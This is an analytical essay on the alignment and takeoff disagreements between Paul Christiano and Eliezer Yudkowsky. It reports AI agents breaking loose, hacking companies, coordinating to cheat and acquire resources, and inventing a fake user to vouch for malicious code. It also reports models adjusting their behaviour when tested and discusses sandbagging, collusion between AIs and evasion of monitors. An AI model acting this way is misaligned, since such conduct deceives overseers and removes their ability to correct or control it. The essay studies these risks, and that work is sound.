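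By late 2026, concern had spread inside the AI companies. *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) covers a post by Jakub Pachocki. Christiano cited Pachocki in his statement on joining the board, and wrote that many researchers and leaders across the industry feared that rapid AI self-improvement was incompatible with safe development. Gibbs reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the race between developers threatened humanity's existence.

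Elsewhere, people still disagreed about whether there was a danger at all. On a rival view called *normal technology*, AI will change the world roughly as earlier inventions did. *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, defended that view as correct "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern. Wang's *INVESTIGATION* (2026), published in the student newspaper *Stanford Review*, described the case for a slowdown as a premeditated campaign by effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Readers have a legitimate interest in who funds a campaign, but Christiano expected this kind of conversation to displace the one about risk.

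Public incidents, including the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, did not produce a consensus. Christiano estimated that the risk over the next year had reached 4% by September 2026, so on his view the dangerous period had begun while experts still disagreed. His forecast came true only if that estimate is about right, since a sceptic could accept all these facts and conclude that experts disagree because there is no danger. The incidents do weaken the more hopeful idea that misbehaving AI would settle the argument by itself.

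### Agreement might not be enough

Christiano also thought there was a good chance that the world would respond "in a totally unproductive way" even if everyone agreed on the risk. In 2019 he was 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new challenge with very large stakes, and the COVID pandemic lowered his confidence. A decision not to build powerful AI would need international cooperation of a kind that has often failed, even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly that restraint by powerful actors only delays the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere.

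A commenter on the essay drew a more hopeful lesson from COVID. Early government responses ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan, so a bad response was not inevitable. Governments also tend to copy each other, and an adviser who understands the problem well can have a large effect once politicians panic. Governments might also take AI more seriously than COVID because it could threaten the power of states.

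Another commenter answered that COVID was the easier problem. Some countries had learned from SARS, good masks and closed borders were relatively cheap, and a virus cannot plan a counterattack. The point about borders seems the most important, because Taiwan could protect its own people whatever other countries did, but closing borders cannot protect any country from an AI takeover that begins elsewhere.

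Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that an elegant slowdown, if possible, would likely be a good thing, but that without a coordinated global one, development continues at breakneck speed. A company can evidently keep building even when one of its leaders sees the case for slowing down. This supports Christiano's claim that consensus does not guarantee a good response, though "totally unproductive" goes further than the evidence. In 2026 Christiano himself thought that developers could reduce the risk considerably on their own by slowing down where necessary and sharing evidence about their safety measures.

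In 2022 another reader predicted that Christiano would become less confident in governments and in useful warnings if he came to expect powerful AI sooner. The reader imagined Christiano's typical future as one in which people were still in control in 2035, minor disasters had served as warnings, and policymakers understood the risk. The reader gave that future better than even odds but expected a shorter timeline. Christiano's views changed roughly as predicted, and in November 2026 he told Patel that risk assessment and governance were probably not mature enough to notice when things started to go wrong.

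### Alignment research that avoids the hard part

Both men think that many alignment projects do little about the main difficulties. Christiano says this is because researchers are drawn to whatever they can make progress on. He thinks that works well in fields where people choose problems just beyond their reach, but people work on alignment because it matters, with no guarantee that it is soluble. Yudkowsky was harsher, writing that the field selects for people who can appear to succeed and publish a paper, and that another billion dollars would buy mostly noise. Christiano allowed for exceptions, saying that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most important problems.

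People normally correct this sort of mistake by seeing which methods work and which fail. But Christiano thought companies could probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so they would not have to solve it until it was too late. One reader doubted this, because nobody can deploy a smart power grid that keeps doing unsafe things. That is a good reason to expect companies to fix faults their customers can see, but they have less reason to fix an AI that behaves well only while somebody can check, which is the case Christiano worries about most.

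He also accepted some of Yudkowsky's technical claims:

- There is probably no reward signal that people would be happy for an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue as hard as possible.
- Training an AI to earn reward does not generally make it want reward, and, as he had argued in 2019, a good score reveals little about a system's motives.
- An AI learns how the world works more reliably than it learns to be nice. If developers train it to imitate a kind person, the most accurate imitation comes from modelling whatever produced the examples, including that person's mistakes.

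A commenter agreed with almost the whole essay but was unsure about the last of these. Before guessing what the system would learn, the commenter wanted to know how developers had trained it.

Christiano also agreed that no existing alignment plan had a particularly high chance of working without a lot of revision. In the comments he added that he knew of no plan with an acceptable chance of success under even mildly pessimistic assumptions. Many people hoped to delay AGI by six months to two years if things looked risky, but he would not call that a plan. The situation had changed little by June 2026, when Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told the podcast host Tom Reed that the leading companies' broadly similar plans could work, but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

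Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that poor odds don't justify pretending the problem is easy. Christiano points out that even if alignment turns out to be easy, people who assume so will probably be wrong about the reason. He recommends maximising the log odds of success, which means judging a project by how much it multiplies the odds. Doubling the odds raises a 1% chance of survival to about 2%, and a 50% chance to 67%. These count as equal gains, so a pessimist and a moderate can support the same project if they agree on how much it multiplies the odds.

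### Years, or possibly months

Christiano expected AI to go from having a large impact to transforming the world unrecognisably in years rather than decades, with a real chance of months. He thought most of the intellectual world wildly overestimated how long this would take, although he has a reputation for expecting gradual progress. One reader had thought he expected gradual progress at every stage, but realised from his replies that he expected the long wait to come before AI had a large impact.

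He reasoned that AI would probably meet no strong technical obstacle around human level, so its share of intellectual work could rise from a tiny minority to a large majority within a few years. For example, suppose AI does 1% of all research, and its output doubles every six months while human output stays the same. AI would do 56% of the research after three and a half years and 91% after five. These numbers are invented, and real growth might slow, but the example shows why a small share today is weak evidence that there is plenty of time. The two men still disagree about whether progress will be smooth or come in jumps.

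In September 2026 Christiano wrote that AI might take over all AI research within several months or several years. If an intelligence explosion followed, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the years since 2017, when the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, appeared. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports the same expectation that AI will speed up its own progress. These are forecasts, so they cannot confirm the 2022 claim. The essay also leaves "large impact" undefined. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a transformation within months did not happen, but one within years is still possible.

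### What remains in dispute

Christiano and Yudkowsky both reject the view that companies will solve the problem by fixing each fault as it appears, or that governments will step in once the danger is clear. Their agreement is not fully independent evidence, since they have argued with each other for years within a small community. But Christiano was hardly deferring to Yudkowsky, whom he repeatedly calls overconfident in the same essay.

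They mainly disagree about how likely success is and what to do. Yudkowsky regards death as close to certain on the current course, while Christiano's estimates are far lower. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments, and with help from AI itself, before the critical attempt. Yudkowsky thinks the problem is far too hard even with such experiments. In a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* (2023), Yudkowsky said humanity should "back off and augment", meaning it should halt AI research and make people more intelligent before continuing.

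The reviewer complained of a "missing mood" in Christiano's essay, and compared AI development to a company that plans to set off a supernova near the solar system and promises to direct the blast away from Earth. The reviewer wrote that a sane civilisation would stop and think, and that Christiano should have said so. Christiano came much closer to saying so in November 2026. Constantin reports that he said of the AI companies' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now". He still did not share Yudkowsky's near-certainty, but he thought a substantial risk that might arrive within a year was enough reason to stop.

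## Where does he disagree with Yudkowsky about alignment?

Christiano listed 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, most of them without argument. Many are about how much researchers can learn and achieve before any AI is strong enough to take over, and others are about whether Yudkowsky's reasoning justifies his confidence. The fullest reply came from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of alignment and wrote the review that compared AI development to setting off a supernova.

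Kosoy divided the field into "Prosers" and "Poets", names she hoped were ridiculous enough to stop people from forming hostile camps. Prosers expect to make progress by reproducing problems in the laboratory and improving their designs. Poets put more trust in theory and in solving problems on paper before they appear in real systems. "Proser" comes from "prosaic AI alignment", the title of a 2016 essay in which Christiano urged researchers to plan for the case where people build AGI without fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. According to Morgan S's *Prosaic AI alignment* (2026), that essay shaped what became roughly the field's standard way of thinking. Kosoy called herself a Poet and Yudkowsky a typical one. Yudkowsky rejected the label because he does not expect solutions on paper to work either.

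### Learning before the critical attempt

Christiano agreed that people must succeed on their first attempt with an AI that could kill everyone, but he thought they could learn about alignment from experiments and failures before then. He complained that Yudkowsky often treated having only one such attempt as if it meant they could learn nothing beforehand. Researchers already had toy models of alignment failures, theoretical questions they could not yet answer, and standards they could not yet meet in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Christiano thought the real difficulty was that nothing forces a company to finish this work before it builds AGI. In his view, this made the institutional problem much harder but had a smaller effect on the scientific one.

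Unlike the Moon, an AI might behave differently during a rehearsal. Yudkowsky argued that researchers would not see many of the problems in advance, because a capable AI might look aligned on purpose. Christiano answered that they can study this kind of deception before it becomes dangerous, and that hiding the other problems does not make the overall odds worse. Suppose researchers have a 50% chance of solving deception and, if they do, a 50% chance of solving everything else. They succeed 25% of the time. If they could see the other problems from the start, they would still succeed 25% of the time, because failing to solve deception is fatal either way. But researchers cannot start on the hidden problems until they have solved deception, and this calculation does not account for how little time they may have left.

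Kosoy agreed that experiments can be valuable, but said that they are most valuable when a solid theory lets people interpret the results and extrapolate from them, and that alignment has no such theory. A commenter on Christiano's essay took a position in between. He suggested that even perfectly competent experimenters would prevent only the really embarrassing failures, and that others nobody could have prepared for might still appear once AI was strong enough to do irreversible harm. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for contexts in which an AI that went rogue could really succeed, and developers cannot collect a series of failures on those inputs.

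They have collected plenty of smaller ones. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking a year since the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. In Toronto, Christiano used a different example, which Field (2026) describes in *'Sock puppets'*. During a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When the human who maintained the code got in the way, the agent invented another user to vouch for it.

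So Christiano was right that alignment failures would appear while people could still study them, but it is less clear how much people can learn from them. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when somebody is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence of alignment as models improve. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* includes the remark that people are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models are not really superhuman.

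The incidents at OpenAI also fit his worry about institutions, because people cannot learn from failures they have not heard about. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that the company did not admit even part of what had happened until the end of July, and that outsiders learned in August that things were much worse than it had implied.

### Using AI before it is dangerous

Yudkowsky doubts that AI can help much with alignment before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. One commenter put his argument as a dilemma in which an AI trained only on small, safe tasks may either be too weak to do a big task or have picked up general intelligence during training. In the second case, it will kill its developers when they ask it to do the big task.

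Christiano expected a much less abrupt change than Yudkowsky did. He thought early systems would learn small tasks with quick feedback, then combine those skills in large projects, at first alongside many people. They would suggest ideas, notice problems with them and propose fixes on a small scale well before they could double the pace of AI research. By the time they could, he thought they could also greatly speed up alignment research. He also found Yudkowsky's stories too dramatic. He thought that before any AI could design microscopic machines that kill everyone, weaker systems would have killed people in more boring ways or transformed research.

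Christiano argued that anyone counting the dangerous research that AI speeds up must also count the safety research it speeds up. He conceded that this does not make the problem go away, since if humans cannot solve alignment, it is not obvious why AIs would.

AI may not speed up alignment research as much as it speeds up AI research. Kosoy suggested that it may be much easier to state a precise goal, and so to produce training data, for AI research than for alignment research. Suppose that, at today's pace, developers are three years of work away from superintelligence and three years of alignment research away from controlling it. If AI makes all research ten times faster, they finish both in less than four months. If it makes alignment research only three times faster, they still have superintelligence in less than four months, but need a year to find a way to control it. They could close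 the gap by delaying superintelligence for about eight months, but only if their competitors did the same or were far enough behind.

A system might also hold back its help. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to cause trouble. Christiano replied that developers constantly train AI to do impressive things, so training weeds out systems that don't. But Kosoy pointed out that developers might train a system in a field with plenty of data and then use it in one with very little, where it could fail on purpose without training ever having penalised this. Alignment research could easily be a field with very little data.

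By 2026 AI had plainly become useful without taking over. Yudkowsky and his co-writers themselves say that agents could now do software tasks lasting hours, and Mowshowitz quotes Christiano's remark that AI development was "increasingly automated". This supports the first half of Christiano's prediction, but it is little evidence for or against the second half, that AI will help alignment as much as it helps everything else.

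Geoffrey Irving, now chief scientist of a new research organisation called Resolution, is hopeful about automating theoretical work. He thinks it may be unusually easy because models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples and verify proofs. A proof that some approach cannot work would also be useful, since it could justify slowing down. But he told Reed that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, and his doubts about the companies' plans are mainly about the step from human-level to superhuman AI.

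Yudkowsky's view has not changed much. In an August 2026 debate with Irving, he said he expects that neither today's human institutions nor anything close to them can align superintelligence (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). Irving raised his hand to show strong disagreement.

### Checking a proof and checking a safety plan

If AI does the alignment research, people have to decide whether to believe it. Yudkowsky argued that people could not check the plans a powerful AI proposed. Christiano called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in almost every field checking a result is much easier than producing it. Kosoy, who disagrees with Christiano on many points, agreed that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge this.

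Mathematics is the best case for Christiano. In 1903 Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the factors took him three years of Sundays. A patient person can check the multiplication in an afternoon, and a computer can do it at once. The check works whether or not the person who found the factors was honest. Most proofs are longer and harder to follow, but if somebody writes one in a formal language, a program can check every step. People then only have to make sure that the theorem is the one they wanted proved.

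A safety plan is different because it can fail even when every statement in it is true. Suppose an AI designs a monitor to catch other AI systems committing sabotage. Reviewers plant 10,000 acts of sabotage, and the monitor catches 9,990 of them. The code works and the figures are correct. But the monitor has learned to recognise the sort of sabotage that reviewers think of, and a cleverer system would do something else. The plan wrongly assumes, without saying so, that real sabotage will look like the tests. A good reviewer might well spot this, but no procedure guarantees it, and the reviewers cannot safely check the assumption by using the monitor on a system that could take over.

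Good reviewers may not be enough if most plans are bad. Suppose they catch 95% of flawed plans and never reject a sound one. If half of all plans are sound, about 5% of the approved plans are flawed. If only a tenth are sound, about 31% of the approved plans are flawed. An AI that wanted to get a flawed plan approved would succeed more often, because it could look for flaws that reviewers miss. Christiano's rule comes from ordinary research, where people proposing ideas usually aren't trying to get harmful ones past reviewers.

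He knew of these difficulties, and in a footnote to the same essay he listed ten obstacles from ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI to tell people what it knows). For example, an AI could tamper with sensors using facts so unfamiliar that people would not recognise the tampering however long they studied the plan, and some bad actions have no recognisable effects for many years. He also described easy checking as one of several ways the problem might turn out easier than the worst case he was preparing for, and not as part of his central hope for alignment.

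One answer is factored cognition, in which people break a large task into small steps and check each one separately. Kosoy thought this would give an AI fewer chances to trick any single reviewer, but doubted that it could work for the tasks that matter, because it treats reasoning as if it were a formal proof, in which each line can be checked on its own. To follow a complicated informal argument, a reader may first have to learn a new way of thinking about the subject, and nobody can learn that from one small piece. An AI might also attack the computer it runs on instead of trying to trick the reviewers.

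Another answer is to have AIs check each other. Yudkowsky expects them to cooperate against people. Christiano replied that developers need not trust the AIs' motives, because they can keep training until they find one that raises compelling objections to the others' proposals. He also doubted that such systems could talk a human judge into anything. Developers would train them mostly for research, so he expected them to become superhuman at research around the same time as at persuasion, and perhaps earlier. Kosoy objected that an AI might compete properly almost every time and then cooperate with the others once, when it mattered, for example to persuade a person to let a dangerous system out. Training could correct this only afterwards, when it would be too late.

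The agents that coordinated at OpenAI in 2026 make cooperation between AIs seem less far-fetched, but they are weaker evidence about AIs that developers have trained to expose each other. The year's results in mathematics, which Christiano found striking, are good evidence that AI can produce work that people can check. But checking is most reliable in mathematics, so the results are weaker evidence about other fields. Hinton was pessimistic about the general case. Field quotes him comparing it to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", with a gap in intelligence that could be much greater.

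### Is a pivotal act the right aim?

Yudkowsky wanted the leading developer to use its AI for one drastic act that would stop everyone else. Christiano thought that looking for such an act gave people an unrealistic picture of the future and of what AI labs should do. He thought aligned AI could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways, such as speeding up alignment research and demonstrating convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. By doing profitable work and fixing insecure computers first, it could also use up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively.

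Christiano also objected on political grounds that a lab powerful enough to restrict everyone's computers could dictate a new world order. Governments would be right to see such a lab as a threat to their existence, and he thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how strongly they would respond. Yudkowsky himself thought that building an AI that could give a lab such power would probably destroy the world. Persuading governments to restrict computing power would be an unusual success by historical standards, but Christiano thought the chance of it was much higher than Yudkowsky's estimate of humanity's overall chance of survival.

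Christiano's alternatives reduce the danger but don't end it. If reckless developers create a 10% risk of takeover every year and aligned AI cuts this to 2%, the chance of avoiding takeover for thirty years rises from 4% to 55%. That is a large improvement, but it still leaves a 45% chance of takeover. The alternatives therefore have to keep improving so that the yearly risk keeps falling. Christiano expected continuing alignment research to achieve this. He had more reason to expect it if progress was gradual, because no single system would then be far ahead of the rest.

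Kosoy shared some of his dislike of the term. She preferred to talk about an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI. This phrase doesn't specify what the system would do, but somebody would still have to align an AI capable enough to be part of it. She thought Yudkowsky's version relied on making an AI corrigible, or willing to let people correct it or shut it down. She preferred an AI that learns what people value and pursues that.

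Since then, Yudkowsky has begun publicly asking governments for the kind of policy change that Christiano had said was the better bet. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement that Yudkowsky helped write for MIRI, says that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, but that "a sufficiently aggressive policy response" could avert it. Yudkowsky may still think a pivotal act would be necessary if governments failed.

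Christiano's own list has done less well so far on demonstrations of risk, since the incidents of 2026 did not produce a consensus. The closest example of his point about free energy is probably Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Yudkowsky and his co-writers describe it as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis after the company found that its Mythos model could hack at the level of a nation state. The project defends against particular attacks, which is far short of making the world safe for the next generation of models.

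### Will interpretability arrive in time?

If people could read an AI's thoughts, they would not need to judge it by its behaviour. Yudkowsky thinks they are nowhere near being able to do this, and that using a thought-reading tool in training would defeat the tool's purpose. If developers train a model until a detector finds no bad thoughts, the model may only learn to have those thoughts in ways the detector misses.

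Christiano agreed that interpretability was hard and that many people were unreasonably optimistic about it. He might have been sympathetic if Yudkowsky had made his claims with moderate confidence, but he thought Yudkowsky was mostly ignorant of the current state of the field and was relying on general intuitions. He also argued that finding a flaw in one way of pursuing a line of research doesn't show that the whole line will fail, because future researchers can choose another way. Christiano said Yudkowsky was suitably open-minded about the tricks future AIs might think of, but much less open-minded about what future humans might think of.

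Developers could keep the detector out of training and use it only as an alarm. That avoids the problem at first, but the problem returns if they respond to every alarm by training a new model and release the first one that passes. If all their models are bad and the detector catches nine in ten, there is an 88% chance that one gets through within twenty attempts. An alarm helps only if somebody is willing to stop when it goes off, so the technical argument about detectors also depends on how companies would behave.

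Kosoy's doubts went further. Researchers do not know in general why a trained model behaves well or badly on new examples. Some models suddenly learn a general rule long after memorising their training examples, and some make absurd mistakes after tiny changes to an image. Kosoy said the informal reasoning common in alignment research did not explain this behaviour. She expected people to learn some of what they needed by building more powerful systems, but worried that they would not learn enough in time unless they stopped building them.

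Christiano's position has weakened most on timing. In 2022 he thought a singularity before 2030 was unlikely, so interpretability researchers probably had at least eight years. One commenter told him that if he expected it sooner, he should also expect less progress in interpretability. By November 2026 he thought superintelligence might arrive within a year. This shorter timeline doesn't show that he was wrong about what the field could eventually achieve, but it makes eventual progress much less useful.

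### Evolution, breeding and training

Christiano thought natural selection, the basis of Yudkowsky's warning about contraception, was a relatively weak analogy for training an AI, mainly because developers can shape training deliberately. He preferred to compare training to animal breeding. If somebody had bred humans to be friendly and corrigible, he thought they would quite likely be so across the whole present range of human ability. If the smartest of these humans kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought those traits might plausibly break down only at abilities far beyond that range.

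Kosoy replied that people might learn to game whatever the breeders were measuring, and the programme could then go badly wrong. Breeders could also start from humans who are already friendly, whereas nobody has an aligned superhuman AI to start from. Another commenter, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's essay, was unsure what would happen in the thought experiment. The thought experiment is a reason to be less certain that training will fail, which is all Christiano claimed when he said it suggested "a much more tentative conclusion".

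In the comments, another reader argued that humans give more reason for optimism about alignment than Yudkowsky allows. People reliably come to care about things in the world, such as dogs and other people, not just their own sensations. Children stay excited about animals after learning that they are made of cells. Somehow a genome with fairly crude rewards produces this millions of times a day. The reader also suggested that evolution never made people want descendants as such because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, and our ancestors had no thoughts about genetic fitness to strengthen. An AI that already understands human concepts might not have this problem.

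A second reader accepted much of this but pointed out that nobody chose what humans would care about. Developers need an AI to care about the particular thing they picked, not just something outside itself. The first reader agreed that being able to choose what an AI cares about was probably what mattered, and human development does not show that anyone can do this.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about training an AI to imitate people. Yudkowsky said developers could certainly build powerful systems this way, but in the limit they would get a system with aims of its own that had worked out how to imitate humans. Christiano thought the question was when this would happen. Language models at the time seemed instead to pursue goals only because they were imitating people who did. He suggested something like 50% was a more reasonable starting point than Yudkowsky's confidence.

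The evidence since then mostly favours Christiano on this point. Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pre-training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that pre-training alone would produce a coherent misaligned AI at 1–5%, down from 5–10%. He lowered his estimate because models had remained predictors even as developers made them much larger. He thought most current models were pretty well aligned. If he had to choose between the considered values of his favourite, Claude 3 Opus, and those of a median human, he would probably pick Claude's.

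He was still very worried about future models, and so was Christiano, because developers do not only train models to predict text. Kosoy had explained why in her review. A model that imitates people uses resources to reproduce everything they do, including their spelling and mistakes, when a user may only want a correct answer. A system trained directly on the task can do it with fewer resources. Developers therefore add reinforcement learning, and lose whatever safety came from imitation. The agents that alarmed Christiano in 2026 were trained to get as much reward as possible, so good behaviour in a text predictor is little evidence of how they will behave.

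### How confident should anyone be?

Christiano's most general criticism was that Yudkowsky raises many good considerations and then makes claims "much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". For example, Yudkowsky treated MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility as a sign that corrigibility was unworkable. Christiano thought the failure showed very little, because society had put very little total effort into alignment and MIRI would probably also fail at most problems that established fields routinely solve. Kosoy agreed that MIRI's failures in general showed little, partly because she hoped her own research would succeed where MIRI's had not, but like Yudkowsky she was pessimistic about formalising corrigibility.

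Yudkowsky would reply that his judgement rests on long experience that he cannot fully put into arguments. Christiano compared this to a mathematician's feeling that a theorem is true. Such a feeling can be excellent, but mathematicians who disagree settle the matter with a proof. If twenty years of thinking about AI had given Yudkowsky better intuitions, he should also predict better than people without them. The relevant predictions that Christiano knew of had gone badly. Yudkowsky had doubted that physicists would find the Higgs boson, which they did in 2012, and had expected AGI to come from a small group rather than a large industry.

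A commenter who had debated Yudkowsky made a similar complaint. Yudkowsky had often said his ideas were hard to explain, and the commenter thought that someone who understood them well enough to be so certain would have found it easier. Yudkowsky did want people to argue with him, though. When another reader said he had privately written a list of objections much like Christiano's, Yudkowsky asked why he had kept it private and said that people who think they have solutions should talk.

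Kosoy sympathised with Christiano here but thought he had missed an important argument. An oversight in a rocket's design is much more likely to make the rocket explode than to save fuel. A good future is similarly a narrow target, so ignorance should make people more worried. This is a good answer to anyone who finds uncertainty reassuring, but it does not show that catastrophe is nearly certain, because whether a design survives an oversight depends on how many of its parts have to work. If ten things must all go right and each has a 90% chance, the rocket has about a 35% chance of flying.

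Christiano thinks alignment has several possible solutions, any one of which might be enough. To be 98% sure that five independent approaches will all fail, a person has to give each one only about a 0.4% chance of success. Yudkowsky can avoid this requirement by arguing that the approaches are not independent, because the same difficulty defeats them all. He roughly believes this, and it may be true. But the 98% then depends on that argument, and anyone who gives it a 10% chance of being wrong cannot be 98% sure of failure unless they have other reasons to expect failure.

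*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues against a figure above 98%, drawing partly on Christiano's work. Its writer finds an AI takeover plausible and worries that MIRI's overconfidence has made people take the danger less seriously. Kosoy thought Prosers were often overconfident too, usually in the other direction, though Christiano less so than most.

### His view of the methods in 2026

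Christiano was never very confident in any particular method. In his 2026 interview, as Patel summarises it, he expected that for the next few generations of models it would help to fix reward hacks (tricks that earn an AI reward without doing what people wanted) and to build better graders (the systems that score the AI's work). But he thought no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

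He could still have given all of them together even odds or better. If three approaches each had a 40% chance and failed for unrelated reasons, at least one would work 78% of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, such as an AI that understands its supervisors far better than they understand it, the figure would stay at 40%. Developers would also need to combine the methods or know which one to trust, which would require testing the methods on a system that might be trying to pass the test.

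He had doubted existing plans since 2022, but his estimate of how much time people would have to revise them had changed. Patel describes the hope that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion itself. This is Christiano's old idea that AI can help with alignment before it is able to take over, but with only a few months to do it. In the same interview, Christiano said that people would quite likely lose control at some point during a rapid intelligence explosion. The plan can work only if the useful research comes before that point and somebody recognises it as correct.

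## Will AI become powerful gradually or suddenly?

Takeoff speed is how quickly the world goes from AI with large effects to AI that far exceeds humans. It is separate from when powerful AI will arrive, since a sudden jump could follow a long wait, or steady progress could start early. For years Christiano was the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, and Yudkowsky of a fast one.

### A slow takeoff is still very fast

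In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which it takes 23 years to double, so even a slow takeoff would mean growth about six times as fast as today's.

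Christiano expected AI that could raise economic growth to about 50% a year to come before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably by years rather than months or decades. His main reason was competition. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody could have spent half as much six months earlier on a weaker AI that could still transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. He also thought AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. He therefore expected extremely powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed a great deal.

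A reply to the LessWrong post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simple model of this, in which human output stays the same, AI can do anything people can, and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output as a share of human output | Growth in total output that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | |
| 1 | 3.7% | 2% |
| 2 | 11% | 7% |
| 3 | 33% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 300% | 100% |

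Total output grows by a factor of 1.98 over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would take that past 2, so this takeoff only just counts as slow. If AI output grew tenfold every year instead, the economy could double within a year once AI output reached an eighth of human output. The economy would have grown by 12.5% over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast.

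Even in the slow version, people who watch economic statistics get little warning. Growth is 7% at the end of year 2, a rate most governments would welcome, and the year in which the economy doubles begins only two years later.

### Yudkowsky's picture

Yudkowsky wrote a long critique of the essay in September 2021 and then argued with Christiano about it. The transcripts came out that November. Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died.

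One of his reasons was that most of the economy is slow to adopt improvements. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time was spent getting permission to sell it. An AI that could build houses cheaply would run into the same laws that stop people from building them. He therefore thought AI might have little effect on output until it was powerful enough to get around governments.

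Yudkowsky also thought that small technical changes could have very large effects. In a nuclear reactor, each round of splitting atoms sets off another. If every round is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, and if it is 1.001 times as large, the reaction grows. Similarly, an AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would have reason to behave, because people would catch it, but it might misbehave once it could hide everything. He accepted that a slightly weaker system would come before the fatal one, but thought it might exist for only a few hours and would not have caused 95% of the damage.

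Yudkowsky's favourite example was human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are much like ours, yet humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have come nowhere close. Christiano replied that evolution did not select apes for usefulness, whereas developers are trying to make AI useful, so they would find any valuable general ability early, when it was still weak. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point. He argued that whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to a brain had made it far more general, so such changes exist and AI developers might stumble on one.

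Christiano thought large jumps mostly happen in fields where few people have spent much money. For example, progress in computer Go jumped when a large laboratory, DeepMind, took over from individual programmers. He expected that by the time AI was dangerous, companies would have invested so much in it that nobody could find an easy improvement everyone else had missed. But he described one likely route to a sudden takeoff, in which people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or are unable to, and then one day start.

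The two men agreed that the danger was real, and one reader asked why it mattered what the world looked like shortly before the end. Another answered that it affects nearly everything people should do to prepare. In a gradual takeoff, researchers can learn from weaker systems by trial and error, and alarming events bring more people into the field. No small group gets far ahead, so large companies and governments matter most. In a sudden takeoff, people have to foresee the problems, and a small group with a secret may build powerful AI first.

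Christiano had written that everyone would probably be "freaking out" by the time incredibly powerful AI appeared. Yudkowsky doubted that warnings would help much, even in a gradual takeoff. He pointed to COVID, which came in fairly predictable waves, yet rich countries did not hurry their regulators or rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses.

### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

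Christiano complained that Yudkowsky could not take credit when events surprised other people, because his view implied no predictions about the years before the end of the world. The two tried to find something to bet on. Economic growth was the obvious choice, but Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was ending.

They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems over two days. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*:

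- **Event:** an AI built before the 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025 Olympiad performs well enough on that year's problems to earn a gold medal.
- **Conditions:** the rules of the IMO Grand Challenge, a competition for AI systems, including the time limits that students have.
- **Odds:** Christiano gave this 8%, and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Christiano later treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%.
- **Stake:** no money, only credit for the better forecast.

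Christiano separately gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. He would normally count problem 6 as the hardest, but his rule was to use problem 3 instead if problem 6 looked easier for machines. Yudkowsky did not give a number for solving the hardest problem.

The terms left some room for argument, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. In a later note on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano wrote that he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until December. He also said that, in judging a claim, he would count only complete solutions, allow the system four and a half hours for each day's problems, and not let a company make a hundred attempts and report the best one.

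In 2021, Christiano at first thought a gold by 2025 was completely out of reach. He raised his estimate after looking at past problems and the scores needed for a medal. He thought the most likely winner was a conventional theorem-proving program in a lucky year, when several problems were of types that are easy for machines.

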